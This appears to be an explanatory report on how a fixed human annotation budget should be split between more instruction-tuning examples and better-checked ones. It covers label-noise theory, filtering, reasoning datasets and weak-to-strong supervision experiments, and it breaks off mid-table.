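# Data quality versus dataset size in instruction tuning under a fixed human annotation budget

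## What instruction tuning is and what an annotation budget buys

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on instructions paired with responses, so that it follows instructions. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After instruction tuning, it answers that the capital is Paris. The question and its answer make one training example, and training sets hold from about a thousand examples to more than a million.

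Each example that people write or check costs money. A team with a fixed budget can buy many cheap examples or fewer carefully written ones, and it must decide how much to spend on checking.

The usual method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token of the response from everything before it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection, write the loss for one example as

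L = −Σ log P(x_j | all earlier tokens), summed over the response tokens only.

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these losses. The instruction adds nothing to the sum, so the model learns what to write from the responses alone. The loss also doesn't measure whether a response is true, so if the writer had put "Lyon", training would have pushed the model toward "Lyon" just as strongly.

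### Who makes the examples

Paid writers made some of the best-known early sets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI screened and trained the contractors, then had them write responses to prompts from its customers and from the contractors themselves. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. According to Willison, in *Free Dolly*, the software company Databricks recruited 5,000 of its own employees to help produce 15,000 pairs. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, though *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) counts even crowd-sourced collections of this kind among those with a substantial annotation cost.

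Many other examples have no human author. Some come from existing language benchmarks that researchers put into instruction templates, a source that *Aya Dataset* (2024) lists alongside human-written pairs and model output. Models can also write the whole example. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) counts 52,000 instructions generated this way in the Self-Instruct set. Scripts that mine web pages work at an even larger scale. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026) matches each document to six instruction templates, generates six instruction-answer pairs and keeps about three on average, so that the pairs take up no more text than the document. An example can also have both human and model authors. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) kept the human instructions and let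 models write the responses.

Lambert writes that human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, but that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. In Lambert's judgement, synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT because strong models write better responses than most people can supply at scale. The exceptions are some of the hardest reasoning problems, and people still have to establish the right answer where models are unreliable. An annotation budget in 2026 therefore makes most sense for specialist writing and checking, and much less for simple factual questions.

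### What "quality" refers to

Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition of data quality, although most authors use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. In practice the term covers several properties, and a team can pay to improve one without improving the others.

A response to the instruction "Name the capital of France in one word" can be false, like "Lyon", or true but in the wrong format, like "The capital of France is Paris". When OpenAI's contractors graded model outputs, they used separate fields to record made-up facts, failure at the task and whether the output met stated constraints. The survey by Qin and colleagues combines these criteria into one definition, which requires a clear instruction and a response that is correct, coherent and pertinent and meets every stated requirement.

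Even measures of correctness, such as an error rate, depend partly on who or what does the checking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the one in the key, and that superficial cues can sway a judge model (a language model that scores examples or compares answers).

Li and colleagues note that a student model trained on a stronger model's responses picks up that model's formatting and way of expressing uncertainty along with its answers. Features of form can also be mistaken for quality when data is scored. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) ranked the examples in two public instruction sets by four simple scores, split each ranking into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin.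 The most reliable predictor of useful training data was the length of the response relative to the prompt. A score for how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning looked good on one dataset, where nearly half of the examples with the highest length ratios happened to fall in its top bin. On the other dataset, the examples with the highest length ratios fell in the middle bin, which did best. The advantage appeared in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out reference text, but judge scores for the models' own answers overlapped heavily.

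The same problem can be too hard for one model to learn from, instructive for another and already easy for a third. Harder examples also don't necessarily teach a model more. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured how much each candidate example helped a model with related instructions when placed in the prompt, and found that harder examples tended to help less. Paying specialists for hard problems may therefore be a poor use of an annotation budget.

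Diversity belongs to the set and not to any one example. A project could buy the flawless Paris example 10,000 times over; average quality would be perfect, and the model would learn one fact. The formulas in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) make the difference exact. Quality there is the average of one score per example. The diversity of a chosen set A, drawn from a pool V of candidates, is

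d(A) = Σ_{v in V} max_{a in A} sim(a, v).

The formula takes each pool item's similarity to the closest chosen example and adds up these values. A second copy of the Paris example adds nothing, because it is never closer to any item than the first copy.

Quality and diversity often conflict. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) concludes that quality mainly helps a model on tasks like those in its training set, and diversity on tasks unlike them. Wu describes one way the conflict arises, which is that aggressive filtering removes rare topics and unusual phrasing along with the errors and so can reduce a dataset's coverage as well as its size.

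### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

Suppose a project pays for n drafts at cost c each. Reviewers check a fraction f of them at cost r per check, and a share k of all drafts survives into the training set. Total spending B and the number of training examples N are then

B = n(c + f·r) and N = k·n,

and dividing one by the other gives the cost per kept example, (c + f·r)/k.

As an invented example, suppose B is $10,000, c = $1.00, r = $0.30, every draft is reviewed (f = 1) and k = 0.6. Each draft then costs $1.30, so the budget covers about 7,700 drafts. About 4,600 of them reach training, at $2.17 each. Without review, the same budget buys 10,000 examples at $1.00 each. Review therefore leaves the project with roughly 5,400 fewer training examples, about 3,100 because drafts are discarded and about 2,300 because money goes to reviewers instead of new drafts.

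The table varies the plan. All of its figures are invented, and the budget is $10,000 throughout.

| Plan | c | r | f | k | Drafts bought | Examples kept | Cost per kept example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1.00 | – | 0 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1.00 |
| Full review | $1.00 | $0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 7,692 | 4,615 | $2.17 |
| Full review, stricter standard | $1.00 | $0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 7,692 | 2,308 | $4.33 |
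| Full review, better-paid writers | $1.50 | $0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 5,556 | 5,000 | $2.00 |
| Spot checks | $1.00 | $0.30 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 9,434 | 8,679 | $1.15 |

The project must choose how strict to be, how much to pay per example, and how much to review. Stricter selection lowers k, the share of drafts kept, and halving k doubles the cost of each kept example. People who argue for very strict selection usually cite the 2023 LIMA study, which used only 1,000 curated examples. Paying more per draft can be worthwhile if it also raises k. In the table, writers who cost 50% more leave the project with more examples than the cheaper writers do, because 90% of their drafts pass.

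Spot-checking drafts gives an estimate of the error rate but does little to reduce it. Suppose reviewers reject four in ten of the drafts they see and never make a mistake. If they check a fifth of the drafts, about 35% of the training set will still be faulty, compared with 40% with no review at all. The assumption that reviewers make no mistakes is generous, since OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another about which response was better only about 73% of the time.

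Full review rejects faulty drafts but does not add sound ones. Under the same assumption, the unreviewed set has 6,000 sound examples and 4,000 faulty ones, while the reviewed set has 4,600 sound examples and no faulty ones. Review is worth its price only if the 4,000 faulty examples do more harm than the 1,400 extra sound ones do good, which depends on the model and on the kind of fault. If reviewers repair faulty drafts instead of rejecting them, k stays close to 1. With these figures, repair yields more examples than rejection as long as checking and fixing together cost less than $1.17 per draft on average.

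The formula leaves out the fixed costs of hiring, training and writing guidelines, and it assumes that writers are also paid for rejected drafts. It also applies to machine-written data, where c falls almost to zero and review becomes nearly the whole expense. For example, if each draft costs $0.01 to generate, and people review every draft at $0.30 and pass 60%, each kept example costs about $0.52.

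### Annotation budget and compute budget

The annotation budget is the money for people who write, label, check or correct examples. The compute budget pays for the processors that train the model and, in many selection methods, score the candidates. Many studies with "budget" in their titles or abstracts fix only the compute side. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, require that the cost of training on a chosen subset S, plus the cost of scoring every example in the pool D, stay below a limit K:

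C_T(S) + Σ_{x in D} C_v(x) ≤ K.

All three quantities count computing operations. The formula has no term for annotation because the responses in the pool are already written. After training more than 600 models, Yin and Rush found that elaborate selection methods almost never justified the computation they used. That finding is useful to a team with a finished dataset and few processors, but it is little help in deciding how to spend money on writers. If 5% of a dataset trains as good a model as the whole, using only that 5% saves processor time but not annotation money, because someone has already paid for the other 95%.

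In *Hidden Cartographer*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) separate the annotation budget from the training budget. They observe that many selection methods compute their scores from the responses, which requires annotating the entire pool first. Their method uses the model's internal activations on the instruction alone to predict which instructions are worth having an expert annotate, then prunes the annotated examples. In medicine, law and finance, it needed annotations for 20–30% of the pool and trained on 10–15%. But both budgets are measured in examples rather than dollars, so a quick factual question counts the same as an hour of legal analysis. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a study of search models, also counts labels and acknowledges that real costs may differ between labelling tasks.

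Whether annotation or computing costs more varies with the project. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models' final training runs. This ratio overstates the relative cost of labelling, because it compares the revenue of whole companies with the cost of final runs alone, leaving out experiments and hardware. Their small-scale example is stronger evidence that annotation can cost more. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which they value at $60,000 by assuming a price of $100 each. Even at a tenth of that price, the annotations would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

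### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which way the best split shifts as prices or error rates change, if its assumptions hold. Yin and Rush, for instance, model performance as a curve that rises toward a maximum with diminishing returns. In their simulation, the best selection method depends on how steeply each method's curve rises, and measuring that steepness requires real training runs.

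A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so it can establish a cause within its own set-up, but the result may not hold elsewhere. Necula and colleagues used one random seed, a tenth of each training set and models of under ten billion parameters, and they did not include annotation cost in their design. Using such a result to decide how to spend an annotation budget requires a further assumption about how much the better examples would have cost to make.

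In an audit, people reread a sample of an existing dataset and count the noise, meaning errors such as wrong answers, mismatched instructions and leftover web text. The count doesn't measure how much those errors hurt a model trained on the data. Project reports are the main source for what teams paid, whom they hired and how much work they rejected, but they rarely compare alternatives. For example, OpenAI did not also try spending the same money on twice as many unscreened contractors, so its report cannot show whether screening was the better use of the money.

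## Theory: more examples, repeated labels or stricter filtering

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels from workers who are sometimes wrong. It can buy one label for each of 3,000 items, or three labels for each of 1,000 items and take the majority vote. The second plan produces cleaner data, but only a third as much. Almost all the theory on this choice concerns classification, where a label is one of a few fixed categories, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and is either right or wrong. Theory on filtering also assumes labels of this kind. Responses to instructions are open-ended text, so the results apply only partly to instruction tuning.

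### One label or several

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, set up the problem with two prices, one for obtaining an item and one for each label on it. In the simplest version every labeller is right with the same probability p on every item, and labellers make their mistakes independently. The probability that a majority of three is right is then

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

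Suppose each labeller independently assigns the correct binary label with probability p. The majority label from three labellers is then correct with probability 0.784 when p = 0.7 and 0.972 when p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, going from three labellers to eleven adds little accuracy. If p is below 0.5, majority voting makes the labels less accurate than using a single labeller.

The team also needs to know how much a more accurate label helps training. By a standard result, a label of accuracy p is worth about (2p − 1)² of a clean label. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, give the bound behind it, which Angluin and Laird proved in 1988. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with its data needs a number of examples proportional to

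d · log(1/δ) / (ε(2p − 1)²).

Here ε is the target error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target, and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the available rules are. The last factor is 1 when the labels are perfect, and noisy labels multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(2p − 1)².

A candidate rule that is wrong on a share e of items disagrees with the noisy labels on a share (1 − p) + (2p − 1)e. Better rules still disagree less often than worse ones, which is why learning remains possible under random noise, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. But noise multiplies the gaps between rules by 2p − 1, and detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)².

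The table applies the result to labels that cost $1 each and are right 70% of the time.

| | One label | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| Worth, in clean labels | 0.160 | 0.323 |
| Worth per dollar if items are free | 0.160 | 0.108 |
| Worth per dollar if each item costs $3 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

When items are free, one label per item is better than three at every level of accuracy, because three votes raise a label's worth by at most a factor of 2.25 but always cost three times as much. Three votes become better once an item costs about as much as a label (97 cents in this example). At $3 per item, five votes are slightly better than three.

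Heinecke and Reyzin also find that voting on every item is a slightly worse plan when items are free, because the number of votes each item needs grows with the size of the dataset. They suggest voting on a small subset to establish the right answers, using those answers to find the best workers, and then having those workers label each remaining item once.

Treating items as free is reasonable for photographs or web comments, which anyone can collect in bulk. In instruction tuning, the item is often a prompt and response that somebody was paid to write, and writing it usually costs more than checking it. At the invented prices used earlier, a draft costs $1.00 and a check $0.30, so the item costs more than three times as much as the label. At that ratio, the rule gives more than one check per draft.

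The rule doesn't measure how much the extra checks are worth, however, because a reviewer's verdict determines whether an example stays in the set, and the model doesn't learn the verdict itself. Take the earlier budget of $10,000, with 60% of drafts sound, and suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time. One review per draft yields about 3,230 sound examples and 920 faulty ones, while three reviews per draft yield about 2,480 and 450. Using three reviews reduces the faulty share from 22% to 16% but leaves 750 fewer sound examples.

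Preference data fits the rule better, because the model learns from the label itself, which is a worker's choice between two responses. If two workers are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree on a share (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2 of the items. A label's worth is therefore twice the agreement rate minus one. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which gives a worth of 0.46 and an accuracy of about 84%. At that accuracy, collecting three votes per item would be the better use of the budget only if a prompt and its two responses cost more than about 2.3 times as much as one comparison. They usually cost less than that when a model writes the responses, so single labels look like the better choice. But the calculation treats all disagreement as error, and some of it is surely a difference in taste.

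### When the simple rule fails

Sheng and colleagues tested the choice on 12 datasets, using decision trees and adding the label errors themselves. When each example cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other, which agrees with the rule. When examples were free, the results fit less well. On a dataset of mushroom descriptions, starting from 100 examples with labels right 60% of the time, buying more labels for those examples worked better than labeling new ones. Starting from 50 examples with labels right 80% of the time, labeling new examples worked better. Under the (2p − 1)² rule, new examples should have been better in both cases.

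Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, attribute such differences to three factors, the first being how flexible the classifier is. They give the example of a classifier that learns to identify people over 65 from noisy labels. If it can only set a single age threshold, it will put the threshold in about the right place despite the errors, and extra examples near 65 will make it more precise. If it can divide ages into any number of bands, it will create a band for every wrong label, so cleaner labels help more. In simulations with 500 labels and workers who were right 75% of the time, simple linear classifiers did best with one label per item, while decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers gained from repeated labels.

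Worker accuracy also matters. Repeated labels helped most when workers were moderately accurate, because excellent workers leave little to correct and a few votes correct very little when workers are barely above chance. The third factor is the budget. Repeated labels did better at first, but single labels overtook them at around 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. Lin and colleagues also stopped voting as soon as the outcome was settled, which is an easy way for any team that votes to save labels. When workers are 70% accurate, the first two agree 58% of the time, so a majority of three takes 2.42 labels on average.

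Large language models are hard to place in this scheme. Like the flexible classifiers, they can memorise a small training set, including its wrong answers, which favours repeated labels. But instruction tuning often makes only a few passes over the data, and it starts from a model with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, whereas the classifiers in these simulations were trained from scratch.

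### Spending extra labels where they are needed

A team can collect more labels for some items than for others. Sheng and colleagues scored each item on how divided its existing labels were and how unsure a trained model was about it, then collected more labels for items that scored high on both. When labels were correct 60% of the time, the resulting classifiers averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly.

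*Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes a simpler version. The team spends most of the budget on single labels, trains a model, and spends the rest relabeling the examples with the highest training loss. At the same total cost, this targeted cleaning matched or beat every alternative in the comparison, including collecting three labels each for a third as many examples. A project that reviews instruction data could similarly send a second reviewer only the drafts that look suspicious.

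Other methods choose the number of labels for each item based on its difficulty. *BUOCA* (Sameki, Lai and colleagues, 2019) collected seven crowd labels per item in a pilot, compared them with experts' labels, and trained a system to predict how many workers a new item needs. For example, a plain tweet about a candidate might need one worker, while a more ambiguous tweet might need seven. The method saved up to 49 percentage points of the labelling budget at the same label accuracy.

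Collecting more labels for harder items is not always right, though. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) give the example of judging from a photograph whether someone is an adult. When the person is a year or two away from 18, even careful workers split almost evenly, and a team with a small budget may do better to skip that photograph and label easier ones. Both of these methods aim to produce accurate labels, which is not quite the same as aiming to produce an accurate model.

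### Finding reliable workers from single labels

Repeated labels have a second use, which is to show which workers to trust. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each worker's error rates from disagreements with other workers. With one label per item there are no disagreements to examine, and the method rates every worker as perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, get around this by comparing each worker with the model being trained. Their algorithm has five steps:

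1. Train a classifier on the raw labels. If an item has several labels, weight each category by its share of the votes.
2. Run the classifier on the training items and treat its predictions as the truth for now.
3. For each worker, count how often the worker's labels match those predictions, category by category. The counts give an estimate of the worker's error rates.
4. Convert every label into probabilities with Bayes' rule. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a "yes" from a worker who is right 90% of the time becomes 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". A "yes" from a worker who guesses becomes 0.5 for each.
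5. Train the classifier again, weighting the loss by these probabilities. A guesser's labels now pull equally in both directions and have no effect.

Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. The method depends on the first classifier learning the general pattern without fitting every wrong label. If the model memorised its training set, its predictions would match every worker's labels, and the third step could not separate good workers from bad ones.

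Khetan and colleagues prove a bound for tasks with two categories. Let T be the total number of labels bought and R the number per item. The classifier's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most

C · √R / (1 − 2β) · (√(d/T) + √(log(1/δ)/T)),

where C is a constant, d and δ are as before, and β measures how uncertain the true category remains after all R labels are in. With T fixed, a higher R means fewer distinct items, which raises √R, but it also lowers β. The best R is the one that makes √R / (1 − 2β) smallest.

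If all workers have the same accuracy p and T is large, β is at most 2p(1 − p) for a single label. At p = 0.825, the expression is 2.37 for one label per item and 2.38 for two or three. Above that accuracy, one label per item gives the lowest bound, which explains the paper's threshold of 0.825.

The threshold should not be used as a hiring standard. At p = 0.7 the expression is 6.25 for one label and 4.67 for three, so the bound favours three labels even when items are free, while the (2p − 1)² rule favours one. Both results are upper limits on error, so the plan with the lower limit may not have the lower error. With 40 workers and a 5% chance of failure, the proof also requires about 1.8 million labels, far more than any InstructGPT-style project collected.

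The experiments favour single labels well below the threshold. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers labelling CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each worker had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise guessed at random, so only about 28% of the labels were correct. With the total number of labels fixed, the new algorithm still had its lowest error with one label per image. The standard method improved as labels per image rose from one to five, so the best number depended on the training method as well as on the workers.

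They repeated the test on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers. One label per image again beat every plan that used more, up to nine per image. The third test used real workers' labels from MS-COCO, where the task is to mark which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. With a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per image was again best.

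The methods were also compared with plentiful labels, nine for every MS-COCO image. The new algorithm scored 0.451 on F1, a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms, while majority voting scored 0.433. Training on the dataset's final, corrected annotations scored 0.512. The new algorithm therefore achieved less than a quarter of the improvement over majority voting that clean labels gave.

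Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, bring the same idea into the fine-tuning of language models. Each worker i gets a reliability score β_i between 0 and 1, and the training objective assumes that the worker gives label y to question Q with probability

β_i · P(y | Q) + (1 − β_i)/K,

where P(y | Q) is the model's own probability for that label and K is the number of possible labels. If β_i is near zero, the worker's label is about equally likely whatever the model predicts, so it barely changes the model. Training adjusts the scores and the model together and needs nothing beyond a record of who gave which label.

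The tests used Flan-T5 models with 80 to 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On Wikipedia comments that workers had marked as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with the method and 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The method came first in all 12 comparisons on three datasets with workers of uneven quality, but the set-up favoured it because the training pools combined only the best and worst workers in each dataset. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, it made almost no difference. A project with well-screened writers would probably gain little from it, although recording who wrote what takes almost no effort.

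Ghiasvand and colleagues' results show what extra labels add once the model accounts for reliability. Using all the available labels on each item instead of one raised accuracy by 1.1 to 5.3 points on the three uneven datasets, but it required several times as many labels. The study did not compare ways of spending a budget.

### How much of a noisy pool to keep

A team with a large pool of examples of mixed quality has to decide how many to train on. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, study this choice in a mathematical model. Each item is a long list of random numbers, and its true label is "yes" if a weighted sum of the numbers is positive and "no" otherwise. A generator labels the training data using weights that may differ from the true ones. Its quality ρ is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones, and its error rate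 is arccos(ρ)/π. A generator with ρ = 1 is never wrong, and one with ρ = 0.9 mislabels about 14% of items.

A filter with its own weights then selects which examples to keep, and its quality is defined in the same way. It can select by difficulty alone or also reject every example whose label differs from its own prediction. An example counts as hard when the filter's weighted sum is close to zero, so that a small change would flip the prediction. A linear classifier is then trained on the examples that remain. Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the classifier's error when the numbers of examples and features are both very large. In every simulation, the formula came within 5% of the measured error.

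Their Theorem 2 identifies the best examples to keep when data is plentiful. If the generator and the filter are both nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error. If the generator is poor but the filter is nearly perfect, keeping the easiest does. Hard examples mark the boundary between "yes" and "no" most precisely, but a poor generator also makes most of its mistakes near that boundary. Because the theorem holds the kept share fixed, it doesn't show how much to discard.

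In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues compared random selection with a filter that keeps hard examples, and varied the share of examples kept. They found the lowest error in each of four situations as follows:

| | Strong generator | Poor generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data** | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| **Abundant data** | Keep a small share of hard examples | Keep everything |

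Heavy pruning worked best only where data was abundant and its labels were good. A few thousand examples from skilled writers look more like the top left cell, where discarding examples does harm. But "little" here means few examples relative to the number of features, and there is no agreed equivalent of that number for a pretrained language model.

The right-hand column is also limited in scope, because the filter in these simulations was only as good as the generator. The table therefore does not cover the case where expert reviewers check a cheap, noisy pool, which is what many annotation budgets pay for.

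A test on ImageNet supports the part of the theory about which examples to keep. One model both labelled the images and chose which to keep. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had learned from only 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. In the second case, the results came close to those from training on the true labels.

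### LIMO, s1 and the larger reasoning sets

The theory's most ambitious application is to a disagreement about mathematical reasoning. Two 2025 projects, LIMO (a different study from LIMA) and s1, trained language models on small sets of difficult problems with worked solutions and did better than models trained on far larger sets. A third study, by Sun and colleagues, found that more data kept helping on the hardest questions. Dohmatob and colleagues collect the figures from these three papers, which all start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and use questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

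| Training examples | AIME 2024, all questions | AIME, hard questions only |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000, selected by s1 from 59,000 | 56.7% | – |
| 1,000 from OpenR1-Math | – | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000, the full s1 pool | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 from OpenThinker | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1,000,000 from OpenThinker2 | – | 64.9% |

In their interpretation, the base model is the generator. It is already competent on most AIME questions, so a small set of hard examples is enough to refine its existing skills. It is weak on the hardest questions and needs a large amount of data to learn the skills it lacks.

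This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the gap between the selected 1,000 examples and the full pool of 59,000 is one question. On the hard questions, 10,000 examples did better than 114,000, so the source of the data mattered as well as its size. The theory also matches practice only loosely. In the theory, the generator is whatever labels the training data. Dohmatob and colleagues note that in LIMO and s1 a much stronger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, wrote the solutions, and that model's quality does not drop when the base model finds a question hard. They also fitted the explanation to results that were already known. A stronger test would be to predict what share of a new dataset is best to keep before anyone trains on it.

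Even if the explanation is right, it has limited relevance to annotation budgets, because the theoretical model has no prices, so discarding an example is free. Discarding was nearly free for s1, where a language model wrote the answers. If people had written all 59,000 examples at $1.00 each, keeping 1,000 of them would have cost $59 per kept example. A team with $59,000 to spend on 1,000 examples would do better to pay for excellent ones from the start. Experiments that filter a fixed pool of instruction data to different degrees give more direct evidence on the best share to keep.

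### How well the theory fits written responses

Voting is the first technique that does not transfer to instruction tuning. If three people each explain why the tides rise and fall, they will write three different texts, all of which may be correct. There is no majority answer, and a difference between two responses is not a sign that either is wrong.

A second response to the same prompt can still be useful as another example of a good answer. *Learning to vary* (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on several human choices for the next word after each prompt. The model matched the spread of human choices more closely as the number of choices per prompt rose to about 16, but adding more made almost no difference. The extra labels taught the model how much people vary, information that a majority vote would have discarded.

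Keeping all the labels has some support even in ordinary classification. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that training on each label separately is better than merging them when labels are very noisy or each item has only a few. The counterpart in instruction tuning would be to keep several responses to one prompt as separate examples.

The question then is whether to spend the budget on more responses per prompt or on more prompts. The closest evidence comes from search. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* compares training sets with equal numbers of relevant passages, spread over all the queries or concentrated on half, a third or a quarter of them. The top search results were best when every query had one passage, and got worse as the passages were concentrated on fewer queries. This suggests collecting more prompts with one response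 each. But the comparison doesn't count the cost of queries, so it is weaker evidence for a project that pays people to write prompts.

The theory also makes errors look easier to correct than they are, because it mostly assumes that they are random and independent and so cancel out over many examples or votes. Writers who misread the same guideline will make the same mistake, and neither a larger dataset nor a vote among them will remove it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations left out correlated errors. Instruction data can also have faulty prompts, such as a garbled question or one that does not match its answer. Diochnos treats noise that can alter the input separately from noise that affects only labels, and the guarantees for noisy labels do not cover noise in the input.

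The results are most useful when annotators choose among fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a draft, choosing the better of two responses, or marking the final answer to a mathematics problem. For these tasks, a team can estimate p from a small pilot, compare the price of a judgement with the price of the item being judged, and work out roughly how many judgements to buy. The team can check these estimates against experiments that use actual prices for cheap and expert labels.

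The theory supports a weaker conclusion about writing prompts and responses. The more a pair costs to produce, the more it makes sense to spend on checking or repairing it before paying for another. How much more depends on how much a faulty response harms a pretrained model, which none of these theoretical models accounts for.

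## Experiments with cheap, error-prone labels and expensive, accurate ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested the theory directly. They set a price for each kind of label, trained a language model on different mixtures, and compared which mixture gave the best model for the money. The best mixture depended on the budget. With a very small budget, the model did best on cheap labels alone, while with a medium budget it did best on a mix of both kinds. Once the budget covered about a thousand accurate labels, cheap ones were hardly worth buying.

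Mallen and Belrose study elicitation, which means getting a capable model to show what it already knows. For example, a model may have learned in pretraining to recognise security holes in complex software, but a developer still needs labelled examples to make it report them, and only expensive specialists can label such code correctly. They take their framing from Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), in which one difficulty is that a fixed budget may not buy enough labels.

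### Weak-to-strong generalization

The cheap labels in the experiment came from a small, error-prone model, a set-up Mallen and Belrose adopted from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they studied small models supervising large ones as an analogy. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The larger model was almost always more accurate than the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

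They measured the effect as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot response people prefer, which is the task in the study closest to instruction tuning.

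Burns and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining has already taught the large model most of what it needs, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. In their tests, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but they still copied some. On the preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often began to lose accuracy before finishing one pass through the labels. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

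Another experiment used weak labels first and correct ones afterwards. A simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal activations averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the large model on weak labels before training the classifier raised this to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels instead gave 82%. The weak labels made the correct ones more useful, but the experiment did not account for the cost of either.

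### The experiment with prices

Mallen and Belrose priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The dollars are notional, and the tasks they had in mind would cost far more per accurate label, so the ratio between the prices is what matters. They used yes/no versions of standard language tests, such as whether a given answer to a science question is right. Each run had five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples. Its predictions on those examples and on up to 50,500 new ones are the weak labels.
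2. Divide the budget between weak and accurate labels.
3. Fine-tune a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels until its score on a validation set stops improving.
4. Continue fine-tuning on the accurate labels, which belong to different examples, and stop in the same way.
5. Measure accuracy on a separate test set, where guessing would score 50%.

The budget covers the training and validation labels but not the 8,000 correct labels that trained the small model. Leaving those out is fair if the small model stands in for a cheap worker, but a team that used such a model would have to pay for them. At $1 each, they would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table.

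The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The purchases are approximate and follow from the reported shares.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Approximate purchase | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 weak | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 weak | 70% | 75% |
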